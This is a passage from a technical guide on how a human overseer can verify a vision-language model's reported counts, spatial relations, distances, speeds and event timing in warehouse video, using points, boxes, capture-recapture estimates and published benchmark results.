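Gemini 3.7 Flash re-tagged the object that was missing its tag, or started over, in 84% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 57% and GPT-5 mini in 33%. The two Gemini models' final answers matched the number of visible tags in 84% and 87% of runs and almost never matched the number of points they had given, which is good evidence that they were counting the tags. Qwen3-VL-8B's answer matched the visible tags almost every time, but it seldom restored the missing tag, so it read off the number without checking the picture.

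An overseer can run the same test without knowing the true count. She deletes a point she has already confirmed, returns the marked frame to the model and checks whether it restores the point. If it doesn't, its claim to have missed nothing is very weak evidence that the count is complete. Restoring the point is only mildly encouraging, because the model had already found that crate once and any it skipped are presumably harder to see.

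### A better record, not a better count

Marking objects gave the overseer something to check but seldom made the answers more accurate. On the photographs of 2 to 10 objects, marking raised four of the nine models' scores, but only Qwen3-VL-32B's gain, from 66% to 79%, was clearly more than noise. No model reliably improved on the photographs of 8 to 80 objects, and several got worse on the dots.

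Pointing helps a model keep track of a count only if the model can point precisely. Models that can't do this add points where there is no object, then either count those points or ignore all the points and guess. When a model's answer differed from its number of points, the answer was closer to the truth 83% of the time. This seems to contradict the advice to count the points, but most of these cases came from models that point badly. For the two strongest Gemini models, the answer was closer only about half the time. If the points and the total disagree, the overseer should distrust both and rely on the points she has confirmed.

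Models also rarely go back to look for what they missed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite added a second round of tags in only 17% of runs. When a prompt asked whether any object was still untagged, its accuracy fell from 45.5% to 39.9%. It tended to respond to the prompt by making a new estimate instead of inspecting the picture again. Asking a model whether it missed anything, the obvious question for an overseer, doesn't seem to work very well.

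Dividing the image may work better. The researchers also cut each image into four overlapping tiles, had models point within each and merged the lists. The totals were poor on dense photographs (3% correct for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), because models marked objects on a border twice and marked nonexistent objects in empty tiles. But across the dots and photographs, the same model's omissions fell from 28 to 17 per 100 objects. An overseer who will remove duplicates and nonexistent objects anyway might accept more of them in exchange for fewer omissions.

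### When the model counts from memory

A model sometimes gives the usual number for a familiar object instead of the number in the picture. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of familiar things so that the usual answer was wrong. They added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and a third leg to a chicken, and removed pieces from a chessboard. Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the edited ones, they were right 17% of the time, and 76% of their answers were the correct answer for the original. The researchers later tested GPT-5, which was right 31% of the time.

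Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised accuracy by about 2 points, and telling them to double-check raised it by about 3. Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't guard against errors, since two of the models gave their most common answer about 93% of the time over five runs. The models may well lose the information after taking in the image. In one small model, a simple classifier using the image features told five-legged animals from four-legged ones 95% of the time, while the full model answered "four" for almost all of the five-legged ones.

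Pointing helps with this because a model that has to mark each leg can't just recite a number. Three models trained in pointing averaged 36% on the edited pictures. When the two Molmo models among them gave points, they counted the legs of altered animals correctly 83% and 90% of the time, against 46% and 49% overall. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of pointing if the models pointed more often on the easier pictures. They pointed in only about half of cases, and did so more often when told to "count the legs" (63%) than when asked "how many legs" (39%). An overseer should therefore ask for the points explicitly.

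Pointing doesn't always help. On the altered chessboards, the 7-billion-parameter Molmo was right only 8% of the time when it pointed, compared with 24% overall. Regular arrangements seem especially prone to errors. When Vo and colleagues drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern, more than half of the wrong answers about that cell matched the cells around it. A neat stack with one crate missing can easily lead to the same mistake, and the phantom the analyst found in a gap may be an example.

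### Estimating what nobody marked

The analyst has confirmed 40 crates but still doesn't know how many the model missed. A second model can help her estimate this through capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of the next catch is marked.

She gives the same frame to a second model and cleans up its list in the same way, which leaves 36 crates. Of these, 32 are also on the first list. The second model therefore found 32 of the 40 crates that the first one found, or 80%. If it found 80% of all the crates in view, its 36 crates are 80% of the total:

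total ≈ 40 × 36 / 32 = 45

Together, the lists contain 40 + 36 − 32 = 44 different crates, so she can now prove that there are at least 44. The estimate suggests that both models missed one more. If the method's assumptions hold, chance error still leaves a range of about 44 to 47 for the total. The report's total of 45 may be right, even though five of its 45 points were wrong.

Cleaning the lists first is essential. If she had left the three phantoms in the first list, the formula would have given 43 × 36 / 32, or about 48. Matching mistakes also change the estimate. If two of the 32 matches were really pairs of neighbouring crates, only 30 would be correct and the estimate would again be 48.

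The most serious problem is that both models may miss the same crates. The formula assumes that a crate the first model missed is no harder for the second model to find than any other. Suppose instead that 30 crates stand in the open and 30 stand in shadow or behind other things. Both models mark all the crates in the open. The first model marks 10 of the hidden crates and the second marks 6, with 2 in common. The totals are again 40, 36 and 32, so the formula gives 45, but there are 60 crates.

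Applying the formula to the two areas separately would fix this example, since 30 × 30 / 30 plus 10 × 6 / 2 is 60. But the estimate for the hidden crates depends on an overlap of two, and would drop from 30 to 20 if the overlap were three. Crates that neither model can detect would not affect the lists, so no formula could count them.

Models seem to share blind spots. Three of the four models that Alghisi and colleagues trained pointed more accurately on the left of the picture than on the right, and the five that Vo and colleagues tested mostly gave the same memorised answers. Using models from different makers may reduce the overlap, but the estimate is still probably a minimum.

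Randomly chosen cells make a better second list, because a random sample is as likely to include a hidden crate as an obvious one. If the analyst opened 200 of the 1,000 cells at random, which would take about 17 minutes, and found nine crates, eight of them among the first model's 40, the estimate would be 40 × 9 / 8, which is also 45. This estimate is imprecise, since it would be 51 if seven of the nine were on the list. The method also depends on whoever opens the crops being able to recognise a crate in shadow. Without opening every cell, the analyst can record that at least 44 crates are in view and that the total is probably 45 or a little more.

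## Checking spatial relations from boxes

The report places the forklift left of the rack and attaches a box for each, in pixels from the top left corner of the frame: [100, 200, 160, 280] for the forklift and [220, 180, 420, 330] for the rack. An overseer with only text can work out that the forklift is farther left, because its box is centred at x = 130 and the rack's at x = 320.

Most spatial claims can be split in the same way, into two located objects and a geometric rule. The arithmetic shows that the relation follows from the boxes, but not that the boxes contain a forklift and a rack. Someone still has to check that by looking at the two crops, which takes about ten seconds. Both boxes also have to come from the same frame, and the claim needs a timestamp, because the forklift may be left of the rack at ten o'clock and right of it at eleven.

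### Left, right, above and below

Comparing centres (or centroids) is the simplest rule, but it gives an answer even when two objects are almost in line. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, an automatic test of whether image generators follow their prompts, added a margin because people don't see overlapping or merged objects as being to one side of each other. Object A counts as left of object B only if the gap between their centres is more than a tenth of their combined width:

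x_B − x_A > 0.1 × (w_A + w_B)

The forklift's box is 60 pixels wide and the rack's is 200, so the margin is 26 pixels. The centres are 190 pixels apart, so the forklift passes the check easily.

The rule for "above" is the same, with heights in place of widths. The forklift's centre is 15 pixels higher than the rack's, which is less than the margin of 23, so under the rule the forklift is neither above nor below the rack. Without the margin, the rule would have classed the forklift as above the rack, although both stand on the same floor.

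Other rules also use the boxes' edges. *SpatialForge* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2026), which generates training questions from photographs, counts A as left of B only if A's centre is farther left and A's right edge stops before B's left edge. If the two tests give different results, it treats the pair as ambiguous. The forklift's box ends at 160 pixels and the rack's begins at 220, so the forklift passes the edge test too.

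The edge rule is sometimes too strict. Most people would say that a worker leaning on the left end of the rack is to its left, even though his box overlaps the rack's. The analyst could decide by comparing the boxes' centres and treat a clear gap between their edges as extra support.

### How wrong the boxes would have to be

The two boxes would have to be off by a total of 190 pixels to reverse the order of their centres, but by only 60 to close the gap between their edges. Sixty pixels is the forklift's whole width, but the rack's box could shift by about 67 pixels and still pass the usual benchmark test, so a rack box that counts as correct could overlap the forklift's.

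The centre rule is less sensitive to box errors. In the worst case that would still pass, both boxes are twice their true width, with the forklift's stretched to the right and the rack's to the left. Their centres would then be at 160 and 220. The forklift would still count as left, because the centres are 60 pixels apart and the margin, which grows with the boxes, is 52. The same is true of any pair whose true centres are more than 0.7 times their combined true width apart, which is 182 pixels here.

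This claim would therefore hold for any pair of boxes that passes the usual benchmark test. A box around the wrong object could still overturn it, so the crops are worth opening even when the arithmetic leaves a wide margin.

### Near, inside, on and behind

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that checks generated images against their prompts and repairs them. The system scores each relation from 0 to 1. It counts a relation as holding at 0.60 or above, as failing below 0.35, and as uncertain in between. An overseer could usefully adopt the uncertain category.

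**Near** needs only boxes. The rule compares two distances, one between the centres and one between the nearest edges, with 18% of the image's diagonal:

near = 0.45 × (1 − centre distance / 0.18D) + 0.55 × (1 − edge distance / 0.18D)

Here D is the frame's diagonal, and a negative bracket counts as zero. If the warehouse frame is 640 by 400 pixels, 0.18D is 136 pixels. The centres are 191 pixels apart, so the first bracket is zero. The edges are 60 pixels apart, so the second is 0.56 and the total is 0.31, which means the forklift does not count as near the rack. In a frame twice as wide and twice as high, the same two boxes would score 0.56, or uncertain. "Near" by this score depends on how much the camera takes in, so a claim about distance in metres needs other evidence.

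**Inside** can also be checked with boxes. Mun and colleagues mainly measure how much of the first box lies within the second. Masks are more exact, but each visible pixel normally belongs to one object, so a crate in an open container may share no pixels with the container's mask. The overseer therefore has to fill in the container's outline before checking whether the crate falls within it. A crate standing in front of the container would also pass this check, so depth matters here too.

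The rule for **on** needs masks as well as boxes. In each column of pixels that the two boxes share, it measures the gap between the lowest pixel of the upper object and the surface of the lower one. The column's score rises as the gap shrinks, and falls to zero at a gap of 2% of the image height (8 pixels here). This tests for contact in the image but can't show that the lower object supports the upper one's weight, so a crate hanging from a hoist just above a shelf could pass.

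**Behind** and **in front of** need a depth map, which estimates how far each pixel is from the camera. Mun and colleagues average the depth over each object's mask, on a scale of 0 to 255. For one object to count as behind another, the averages must differ by about 17 to 21 steps, depending on how closely the objects line up in the frame. The scale is adjusted to each picture, so it gives the objects' order but not their distances. The overseer only has to compare two numbers, but she is trusting the model that made the depth map, which should preferably not be the model that wrote the report.

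Average depth can mislead when an object is long or full of holes. If a rack runs away from the camera, its average depth matches neither its near end nor its far end. If the overseer averages over the rack's box instead of its mask, she also includes the wall visible between the shelves. Liu and colleagues account for uneven objects by comparing each pair of objects on both median depth and 90th-percentile depth, which reflects an object's far side. They discard the pair if both measures are reliable but order the objects differently.

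### Whose left?

So far, "left" has meant left as the camera sees it. Now suppose a worker stands at the back of the warehouse, facing the camera. Everything on the camera's left is on his right, so for him the forklift is to the right of the rack, even though the boxes haven't changed.

Liu and colleagues turn this into a rule that keeps the answer from the camera's viewpoint when the person faces away from the camera and reverses it when the person faces the camera. In one of their examples, a man in a striped polo shirt appears to the left of a man in a blue cap. The man in the cap is facing the camera, so the man in the striped shirt is on his right.

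They classify people only as facing toward or away from the camera, because they consider finer directions hard to determine reliably from ordinary photographs. The rule doesn't cover a worker standing side-on. If he faces the right edge of the frame, his left side is farther from the camera, so checking a claim about his left requires a depth map.

Some objects have a front, which can make "left" and "right" ambiguous. *AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a sofa that faces the viewer. "The plant right of the sofa" could mean the plant on the viewer's right or the one on the sofa's own right, which is the viewer's left. The paper calls the viewer's frame of reference egocentric and the sofa's allocentric. "The crate left of the forklift" is ambiguous in the same way, because a forklift also has a front.

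To train models to answer in both frames, Chen and colleagues paired pictures and short questions, such as "Where is the refrigerator?", with an answer in each frame. The collection includes 1,000 hand-annotated examples for testing. GPT-4o drafted the answers, an object detector and depth estimates corrected the positions, and people fixed the remaining errors. The allocentric direction was especially error-prone because it depends on which way the object faces.

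The paper also cites results from two earlier benchmarks, COMFORT++ and 3DSRBench, on which models did little better than guessing when they had to take an allocentric view. LLaVA-NeXT scored 48%, SpatialVLM 46% and Molmo 36%. Newer models may well do better, but the analyst doesn't need a model to change the viewpoint. She can get the answer from the camera's view using the boxes, open a crop of the worker to see which way he faces, and reverse the answer herself if necessary.

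The report doesn't specify the viewpoint for "left." The boxes support the claim from the camera's position, so the analyst asks the model to confirm that reading and records that the forklift is left of the rack *from the camera's position*.

### Good boxes, wrong answer

Boxes include some background, so two of them can overlap even when the objects don't touch. *Spatial Query Execution as Verifiable Rewards for Multi-step Spatial Reasoning* (Pyo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two separate polygons whose boxes overlap. Similarly, a leaning ladder fills only a small part of its box, and a crate on the floor beneath it may lie entirely within that box. The box rule would then place the crate inside the ladder, an error that masks would fix.

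Boxes would not help with a relation that holds in the picture but not in the room. If a crate stands on the floor behind a low table that hides its lower half, the visible part of the crate meets the table's top edge, so the crate would easily pass the test for "on". Similarly, when a camera looks down at a floor, things farther away appear higher in the frame, so a crate that seems to be above another may only be behind it. The overseer needs depth information to catch either mistake.

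Several objects may also fit the same description. If there is a forklift on each side of the rack, the claim is true of one and false of the other. Mun and colleagues' system uses the detection with the highest confidence, which is the forklift that is easiest to recognise and may not be the one the claim is about. Asking the model for a box around every forklift and rack in view is safer. If the relation holds for every pair, it doesn't matter which pair the claim is about. Otherwise, the overseer has to ask which pair was meant. The model can also leave out a forklift, so a single box is only weak evidence that there was only one.

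Finally, the model may draw both boxes correctly and then write "right" when they show "left". The overseer should work out the relation from the boxes, just as she counts points instead of trusting a stated total. But the model may have answered correctly from the worker's point of view, so it makes sense to ask whose point of view it used before rejecting the claim.

None of these checks would detect a mirrored recording, which swaps every left and right from the camera's position. Backwards lettering on a crate would reveal the mirroring.

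### How well the rules match human judgment

Most of the evidence on box rules comes from scoring generated images, where a program checks whether a picture shows, for example, a dog to the left of a cat. In the *GenEval* study, five people annotated each of 1,200 images. On prompts about position, the program agreed with a person 82.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 79.7% of the time. Position was the only category in which the program agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other.

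This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rejected nearly every picture could have agreed with people quite often. The pictures came from two image generators and a search engine for existing images, and by the program's own count, only 3% to 13% of their pictures had the right objects in the right places.

A later test gave much weaker results. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) combined a detector that accepts any object name with a rule that compares centres, and applied it to pictures from six newer generators. Four people rated how well 500 pictures matched their prompts on a scale from 1 to 5, and 100 of the prompts were about spatial relations. For those 100, the program's scores correlated at 0.26 with the human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The correlation for *GenEval*'s program on the same pictures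 was 0.05. Across all five categories of prompt, the newer program's correlation was 0.22, and it fell to 0.10 when the researchers stopped rounding the average ratings.

Bad boxes probably don't explain this. The researchers inspected 24,012 boxes by hand and found that 96.6% were correct, and the four raters agreed closely with each other. But the inspection didn't cover objects the detector had missed, which count against the relation. When the researchers removed the step that matches different names for the same thing, such as "albatross" and "bird", the average spatial score on the same pictures fell from 0.40 to 0.10. People may also have marked pictures down for faults unrelated to position.

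An overseer should therefore distinguish "I couldn't find the object" from "the relation is false". These programs have to find the objects without anyone checking the results, while the analyst avoids much of the risk of a mistaken detection by opening two crops.

She could also skip the geometry and ask a second VLM whether the forklift is left of the rack. Mun and colleagues tried something similar, replacing their detectors and rules with a VLM that judged every requirement. The system's overall score fell from 71.5% to 63.7%, but its score for positions barely changed, from 81.1% to 79.8%. For checking positions, the main advantage of the rules is that an overseer can redo the arithmetic herself.

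### Which relations boxes can settle

| What the overseer needs | Relations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | Left, right, above and below as the camera sees them; near, relative to the frame | The forklift is left of the rack |
| Masks as well | Touching or overlapping in the picture | The crate touches the ladder |
| Depth as well | Behind and in front of; usually also on, inside, and near in the room | The crate is on the table |
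| An agreed viewpoint | Left and right of a person, or of an object with a front | The crate is on the worker's left |
| A judgment of function | Blocking, guarding | The forklift is blocking the fire exit |

Boxes and a depth map could show that the forklift in the last row is parked in front of the fire exit. Whether it is *blocking* the exit depends on a standard, as with the unsafe stack, and no box, mask or depth map contains that standard. If the site requires a metre of clear space at exits, the claim can be checked by measuring distance.

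"Guarding" is even harder to check because, like the claim that a man meant to steal, it depends on a person's purpose. The overseer can confirm only that someone is standing by the door.

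## Checking distances, sizes and speeds

A model's report places a worker 10 metres away and includes a box around him. The box gives his position and height in pixels, but nothing in the frame is marked in metres. When the analyst asks where the distance is measured from, the model's answer is the camera.

### Why one image does not fix scale

A small object near the camera can look exactly like a large one farther away. In the simplest model of a camera, the pinhole, light travels in straight lines from the object through a small hole to the image behind it. This makes two triangles of the same shape, one on each side of the hole, so height divided by distance is the same for both:

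H / Z = h / f

H is the object's real height, Z its distance from the camera and h its height in the image in pixels. The focal length, f, is the distance from the hole to the image, also in pixels. Rearranging gives the distance:

Z = fH / h

The image supplies only h. If f is 1,000, a man 1.7 metres tall is 170 pixels high at a distance of 10 metres, and so is a 17-centimetre figurine at 1 metre. The lens adds a second ambiguity, because doubling both the focal length and the distance leaves the height in pixels unchanged. The same man would also be 170 pixels high at 20 metres if f were 2,000. *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026) sets out both ambiguities formally.

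Other objects in view can help a viewer tell zoom from camera distance, because moving the camera back while zooming in changes how large near things look beside far ones. But the viewer can't use them to tell the real warehouse from a perfect scale model of all of it.

### The worker at 10 metres

The analyst asks the model how it calculated the distance. The model assumed that the man is 1.7 metres tall and that the focal length is 1,000 pixels. Its box around him is 170 pixels high, which does give 10 metres. An overseer with only text could confirm the arithmetic, but the box height is the only one of the three numbers that the model can point to in the image.

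| Number | Value | Source | Plausible range | Distance if only this varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height in the frame | 170 pixels | The box, which she can check | 165 to 175 | 9.7 to 10.3 m |
| Real height | 1.7 m | Assumed | 1.5 to 1.9 m | 8.8 to 11.2 m |
| Focal length | 1,000 pixels | Camera data, or assumed | 900 to 1,100 | 9.0 to 11.0 m |

If all three are wrong in the same direction, the distance could be anywhere from 7.7 to 12.7 metres.

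The height in pixels is useful only if the box runs from the man's head to his feet and he is standing upright. If a crate hides the lowest quarter of him, the 170 pixels cover about 1.28 metres of his height and he is really 7.5 metres away. A loose box matters more here than it did when checking "left of". A box half or twice the right height can still pass the usual benchmark test, but it would put him at 20 metres or 5 metres.

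She needs the camera's specification to find the focal length. Lens makers give focal length in millimetres, so to convert it to pixels she multiplies by the image's width in pixels and divides by the sensor's width in millimetres. A 7.5 mm lens with a sensor 4.8 mm wide and an image 640 pixels wide gives 1,000 pixels. If someone has since shrunk the video to half its original width, the focal length is 500 pixels, and using the old figure would double every distance.

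### What to ask for

1. Ask what the distance is between, and which object gave the scale.
2. Ask for that object's assumed size, the camera data and the formula, with a source for each number.
3. Open a crop to check that the reference object is what the model claims and that the box fits it from end to end.
4. Redo the calculation.
5. Vary each assumption alone, then all of them together.
6. Accept the resulting range. If the model can't supply the assumptions, reject the number.

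*SceneRuler* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps this kind of record. It answers questions about a video by fitting a small 3D scene to it, and it labels each number as a fact the user supplied, a convention such as the strength of gravity, a typical size, a fit to the video, or a model's guess. It uses the guesses only as starting values. An overseer can ask any model for the same labels, though she will have to check that they are true. She will probably have to ask for the uncertainty too, since *PhysVista* (2026) lists estimating scale and recognising physical uncertainty among the things VLMs still do poorly.

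The best references are objects made to a standard size. For their own test videos, He and colleagues used regulation footballs and basketballs and a type of ceiling light panel 1.22 metres long. A standard pallet at the worker's feet would be a better reference than the worker, whose height the model guessed.

The reference must also be at about the same distance as the target, or the calculation must correct for the difference. Models don't always do this. *No Labels, No Problem* (Marsili and Gkioxari, 2025) shows GPT-5-Thinking comparing a coffee table with a sofa by their pixels alone and wrongly concluding that the table was six times shorter. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) found the reverse mistake. Models that use size as a cue to distance do worse when the farther object is larger.

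### Speed

A speed needs a scale and a clock. If an object of known size moves sideways across the frame, its size in metres divided by its size in pixels gives the metres per pixel, and its speed is

v = (H / h) × d × r / N

where d is how far it moves in pixels, r the frame rate and N the number of frames it takes. The focal length has dropped out, so the overseer needs no camera data as long as the object stays at the same distance from the camera.

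The forklift's box is 80 pixels high. If the forklift is 2 metres tall, each pixel is 2.5 centimetres. If it moves 120 pixels in 30 frames, at 15 frames per second, it covers 3 metres in 2 seconds, or 1.5 metres per second. Allowing for a height between 1.8 and 2.2 metres and an error of one frame at each end, the speed is between 1.3 and 1.8 metres per second. A wrong frame rate would matter more. If the camera really recorded 10 frames per second, the speed is 1 metre per second.

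Timing errors matter more in short clips. With the same error of one frame at each end, a movement that seems to take three frames could have taken anywhere from one to five, so the speed could be between 0.6 and 3 times the estimate. Over hours, timing errors matter less than missed passes. Measuring movement towards the camera requires the distance formula again, and therefore the focal length. The worker's image would grow from 170 to 189 pixels if he came one metre closer.

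Acceleration is much more sensitive to measurement error, because it depends on the difference between two speeds. If the analyst calculates it from three consecutive frames and the middle position is off by one pixel, the forklift's calculated acceleration changes by about 11 metres per second squared, which is more than the acceleration due to gravity. Using positions a second apart reduces that error to 0.05 metres per second squared.

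### Measuring or remembering

A model could skip all of this and answer with a typical value. Workers are usually about 1.7 metres tall and forklifts usually drive slowly, so the answer may be close even if the model measured nothing. Several benchmarks are relevant to how often this happens.

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind. VSI-Bench has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor spaces, including questions about the sizes of objects and the distances between them. The paper also introduced mean relative accuracy (MRA) to score numerical answers. MRA is the share of ten error limits, from 50% down to 5%, that an answer stays within. If the true distance is 10 metres, an answer of 8.8 metres is 12% off, so it stays within eight of the limits and scores 80 out of 100. An answer that scores 50 is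 off by 25% to 30%.

Metric VQA, from *Ill-Posed by Design* (Meivar, Perek and colleagues, 2026), includes 331 questions about objects that the researchers measured with a tape in cluttered everyday scenes. An answer counts as correct if it is within 10% of the measured value. In *Metric-Bench*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the model the true measurements of several objects in a room and ask for those of another. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) has 3,355 questions about the size, speed or acceleration of moving objects, each with one known quantity to set the scale. Its looser version of MRA gives some credit for errors of up to 90%, so its scores aren't comparable with the others.

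| Test | Scoring | Model | Model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, object size | MRA | GPT-5 | 73.3 | 60.4 |
| VSI-Bench, distance | MRA | GPT-5 | 34.5 | 47.0 |
| Metric VQA, everyday scenes | Within 10% | Qwen3.5-397B | 30.8 | 39.3 |
| Metric-Bench | MRA | GPT-5 mini | 37.8 | 76.8 |
| QuantiPhy | Looser MRA | ChatGPT-5.1 | 53.1 | 55.6 |

The VSI-Bench scores come from *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), which also lists the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. That score is 32.0 for distance, and GPT-5 barely beat it. Size is easier to guess than distance because objects of one kind tend to be of similar size, while the distance between a keyboard and a television could be almost anything. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) likewise suggests that GPT-5's advantage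 over people on size comes from knowing how big things usually are.

Meivar and colleagues tested this more strictly by giving ChatGPT 5.5 their questions without the pictures. On the questions with tape-measured answers, it came within 10% of the measurement 36.9% of the time, more often than any of the 12 open VLMs that saw the pictures. Part of that lead is due to ChatGPT being a stronger model, but the open models also gained little from the pictures. Qwen3.5-397B scored 24.8% without them and 30.8% with them. The models did use the picture to identify the object, since showing a different object reliably lowered accuracy for eight of the 12. Bending the picture's straight lines, which should disturb any calculation from perspective, reliably lowered it for only one. They conclude that a VLM's estimate in centimetres "should not be treated as a measurement".

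Reference objects should help, and some older evidence suggests they do. In *Reasoning Paths with Reference Objects Elicit Quantitative Spatial Reasoning*, Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) asked 271 questions about sizes and distances and accepted answers between half and twice the true value. GPT-4o succeeded 83% of the time when it mentioned a reference object, such as a kitchen counter of standard height beside a stack of towels, and 64% of the time when it mentioned none. Telling models to use references raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by over 40 points, but mostly because it had been refusing to give any measurement. The benchmark counted those refusals as failures, although it was arguably right to answer that the image doesn't settle the question.

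A model may not use the sizes it is given. The model that Xi and colleagues trained for their task scored 47.6 with no references, 48.6 with four and 46.9 with five. People did far better on the same kind of question, so the references were usable.

### Change the reference and ask again

To test whether models use the quantity they are given, Li and colleagues multiplied it by factors from 0.001 to 700 without changing the video, so the correct answer changed by the same factor. On a subset of 161 cases, ChatGPT-5.1's score fell from 56.1 to 15.4, mostly because models kept giving answers of ordinary size. It still scored 39.0 without the video, and the older ChatGPT-5 scored higher without the video (50.8) than with it (34.2).

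Many of those changes were absurd, such as a car a kilometre long, which gives a model some reason to disregard them. The analyst can try a milder change by telling the model that the worker is 1.9 metres tall and asking for the distance again. The answer should rise from 10 metres to about 11.2. If it stays at 10, the formula in the model's working probably did not affect its answer.

Yu, Niu and He (2026), in *Answer-Level Trust Selection for Physical Vision-Language Reasoning*, propose nearly the opposite rule. Their method for accepting or rejecting individual answers is less likely to accept an answer that changes when the stated quantity is altered, because they take this to mean that the model is following the text instead of the video. That makes sense if the video itself provides a scale. But when the stated quantity is the only source of scale, the answer should change with it,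 and their results suggest that the rule may wrongly reject such answers. At a setting that accepted half of all answers, the method rejected 95.8% of the wrong answers that changed, but kept only 11.1% of the comparable correct ones.

They also found that repeating the question helps as little here as it did with counting. When they kept only the answers that a model repeated most consistently, they caught just 1.3% of those that were stable but wrong.

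Asking a model to show its working can also make its answer worse. When Li and colleagues led models through the pixel measurement, the scale and the conversion one question at a time, most did worse, and ChatGPT-5.1's score fell to 27.7. Errors in the early steps carried through to the end. The working is still useful because the analyst can replace a bad pixel measurement with her own.

Giving the arithmetic to a program helps if the measurements are good. Grange and Glantz (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, gave a small VLM tools for detecting objects, estimating depth and calculating distances, and its MRA on distance rose from 46 to 74. On object size, the model scored 58 without tools, 61 when the tools used boxes from the best real detector, and 97 when they had the true 3D boxes.

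### What other measurements add

**Calibration** gives the focal length and corrects for distortion, but distinguishing the man from the figurine still requires a known length. The camera's height above the floor is enough if the floor is flat. If the camera is 3 metres up and nearly level, a worker whose feet are 300 pixels below the horizon is about 1,000 × 3 / 300 = 10 metres away. This estimate doesn't depend on his height, so it is a useful check on the first calculation, although an error in the focal length would affect both.

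**Stereo** uses two cameras a known distance apart. A nearby object shifts more between the two views than a distant one. Its distance is the focal length times the gap between the cameras, divided by the shift. With cameras 20 centimetres apart, a shift of 20 pixels means 10 metres, and an error of one pixel changes the estimate by about half a metre. At 40 metres the shift is only 5 pixels, and the same error can put the estimate anywhere from 33 to 50 metres.

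**Depth sensors** measure distance directly, for example by timing reflected light, but their range is limited and they have trouble with some shiny or dark surfaces. A depth map that a model estimates from one image is much weaker evidence. It may put objects in the right order but get their distances in metres wrong. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) attributes these errors to unknown camera settings and the variety of scenes, and adds that the scale can drift from one part of an image to another. Scaling the map to fit a rack of known size would therefore not guarantee correct distances at the far wall.

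**Gravity** can set the scale if something falls freely. A box dropped from rest falls about 78 centimetres in 0.4 seconds. If it falls 78 pixels, each pixel is a centimetre and the box is 10 metres away. But 0.4 seconds is only six frames at this frame rate, and miscounting by one would change the estimated distance to 7 or 14 metres.

If none of these is available, an overseer can combine several guessed sizes, roughly as *UniMetric* (2026) does automatically. Independent errors partly cancel, but a wrong focal length would shift every estimate in the same direction.

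Even a known scale may not be enough to determine the quantity a question asks for. Software by He and colleagues fixed the scale in all 158 QuantiPhy questions they tested but could determine the requested quantity in only 47. For one video, it had the diameter of the billiard balls but not the camera's height and tilt or one ball's position along the table, so it left the distance between two balls undetermined. Its final answers scored 78.1 on the 47 determined questions and 67.9 on the rest. That difference is useful, but a score of 78.1 still leaves sizeable errors. Gemini-4-Carbon, a newer model answering directly, scored 62.4 overall.

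### Weight, temperature and force

Some quantities, such as mass, have no extent in the picture, so an analyst cannot draw a box around them. A sealed crate half a metre on each side could hold 4 kilograms of foam or 125 kilograms of water. If the analyst knew the contents, the crate's volume would limit how much they could weigh, but overestimating each side by 10% would overestimate the volume by 33%. A worker straining to lift the crate is evidence that it is heavy, but the strain doesn't show its exact weight.

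An ordinary camera doesn't record temperature. Frost on a pipe suggests that the pipe's surface is near or below freezing, but doesn't give an exact temperature. A thermal camera gives a closer estimate, but it needs a correction for the material, because shiny metal gives off less infrared light than painted metal at the same temperature.

Calculating a force requires both a mass and an acceleration. If a 3,000-kilogram forklift hits a rack at 1.5 metres per second and stops in a tenth of a second, the average force is 45,000 newtons. If it stops in two tenths of a second, the force is half that, and the extra tenth of a second is one and a half frames of video at 15 frames per second.

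Benchmarks provide little evidence about the accuracy of such numbers. Li and colleagues cite PhysBench, which includes questions about properties such as mass and friction. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 60% of its questions right, compared with about 95% for people. But those questions were qualitative, and choosing the heavier of two objects is much easier than estimating a weight in kilograms.

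The analyst should treat distances, sizes and speeds as underdetermined unless the frame shows an instrument. If a model points to the display of a scale or thermometer, she can open the crop and read the display herself. Then she only has to ask whether the instrument was working and what it was measuring.

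## Checking order and cause in video

The report claims that the alarm came before the worker's fall and caused it. It puts the alarm at 3:12:40 in the recording and the fall at 3:12:42. An overseer who has only the text can see that the alarm's timestamp is earlier, but both events last for a while, and each timestamp marks only one moment.

A claim about order compares the times of two events, so the analyst asks the model when each event started and ended. In the model's answer, the alarm rang from 3:12:40 to 3:13:10, and the worker went from standing to lying on the floor between 3:12:40 and 3:12:42.

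### What "then" can mean

In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen listed the thirteen ways two time intervals can relate, and in five of them the alarm starts first.

| Alarm's relation to the fall | What happens | "The alarm, then the fall"? |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The alarm stops, and later he slips | True |
| Meets | The alarm stops at the moment he slips | True |
| Overlaps | The alarm stops while he is falling | True only of the starts |
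| Finished by | The alarm stops at the moment he lands | True only of the starts |
| Contains | The alarm is still ringing after he lands | True only of the starts |

The alarm rang for 30 seconds, so the fall happened during it, and "preceded" can only mean that the alarm started first. The model's timestamps don't show even that, because both intervals start at 3:12:40.

The analyst also has to decide when a fall starts. If the worker stumbled for two seconds before he went down, the model might mark only the moment he hit the floor. An alarm that began mid-stumble would then seem to come before the fall, although he was already losing his balance. For a claim about cause, the fall should be timed from the first sign that he was losing his balance.

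### The gaps between frames

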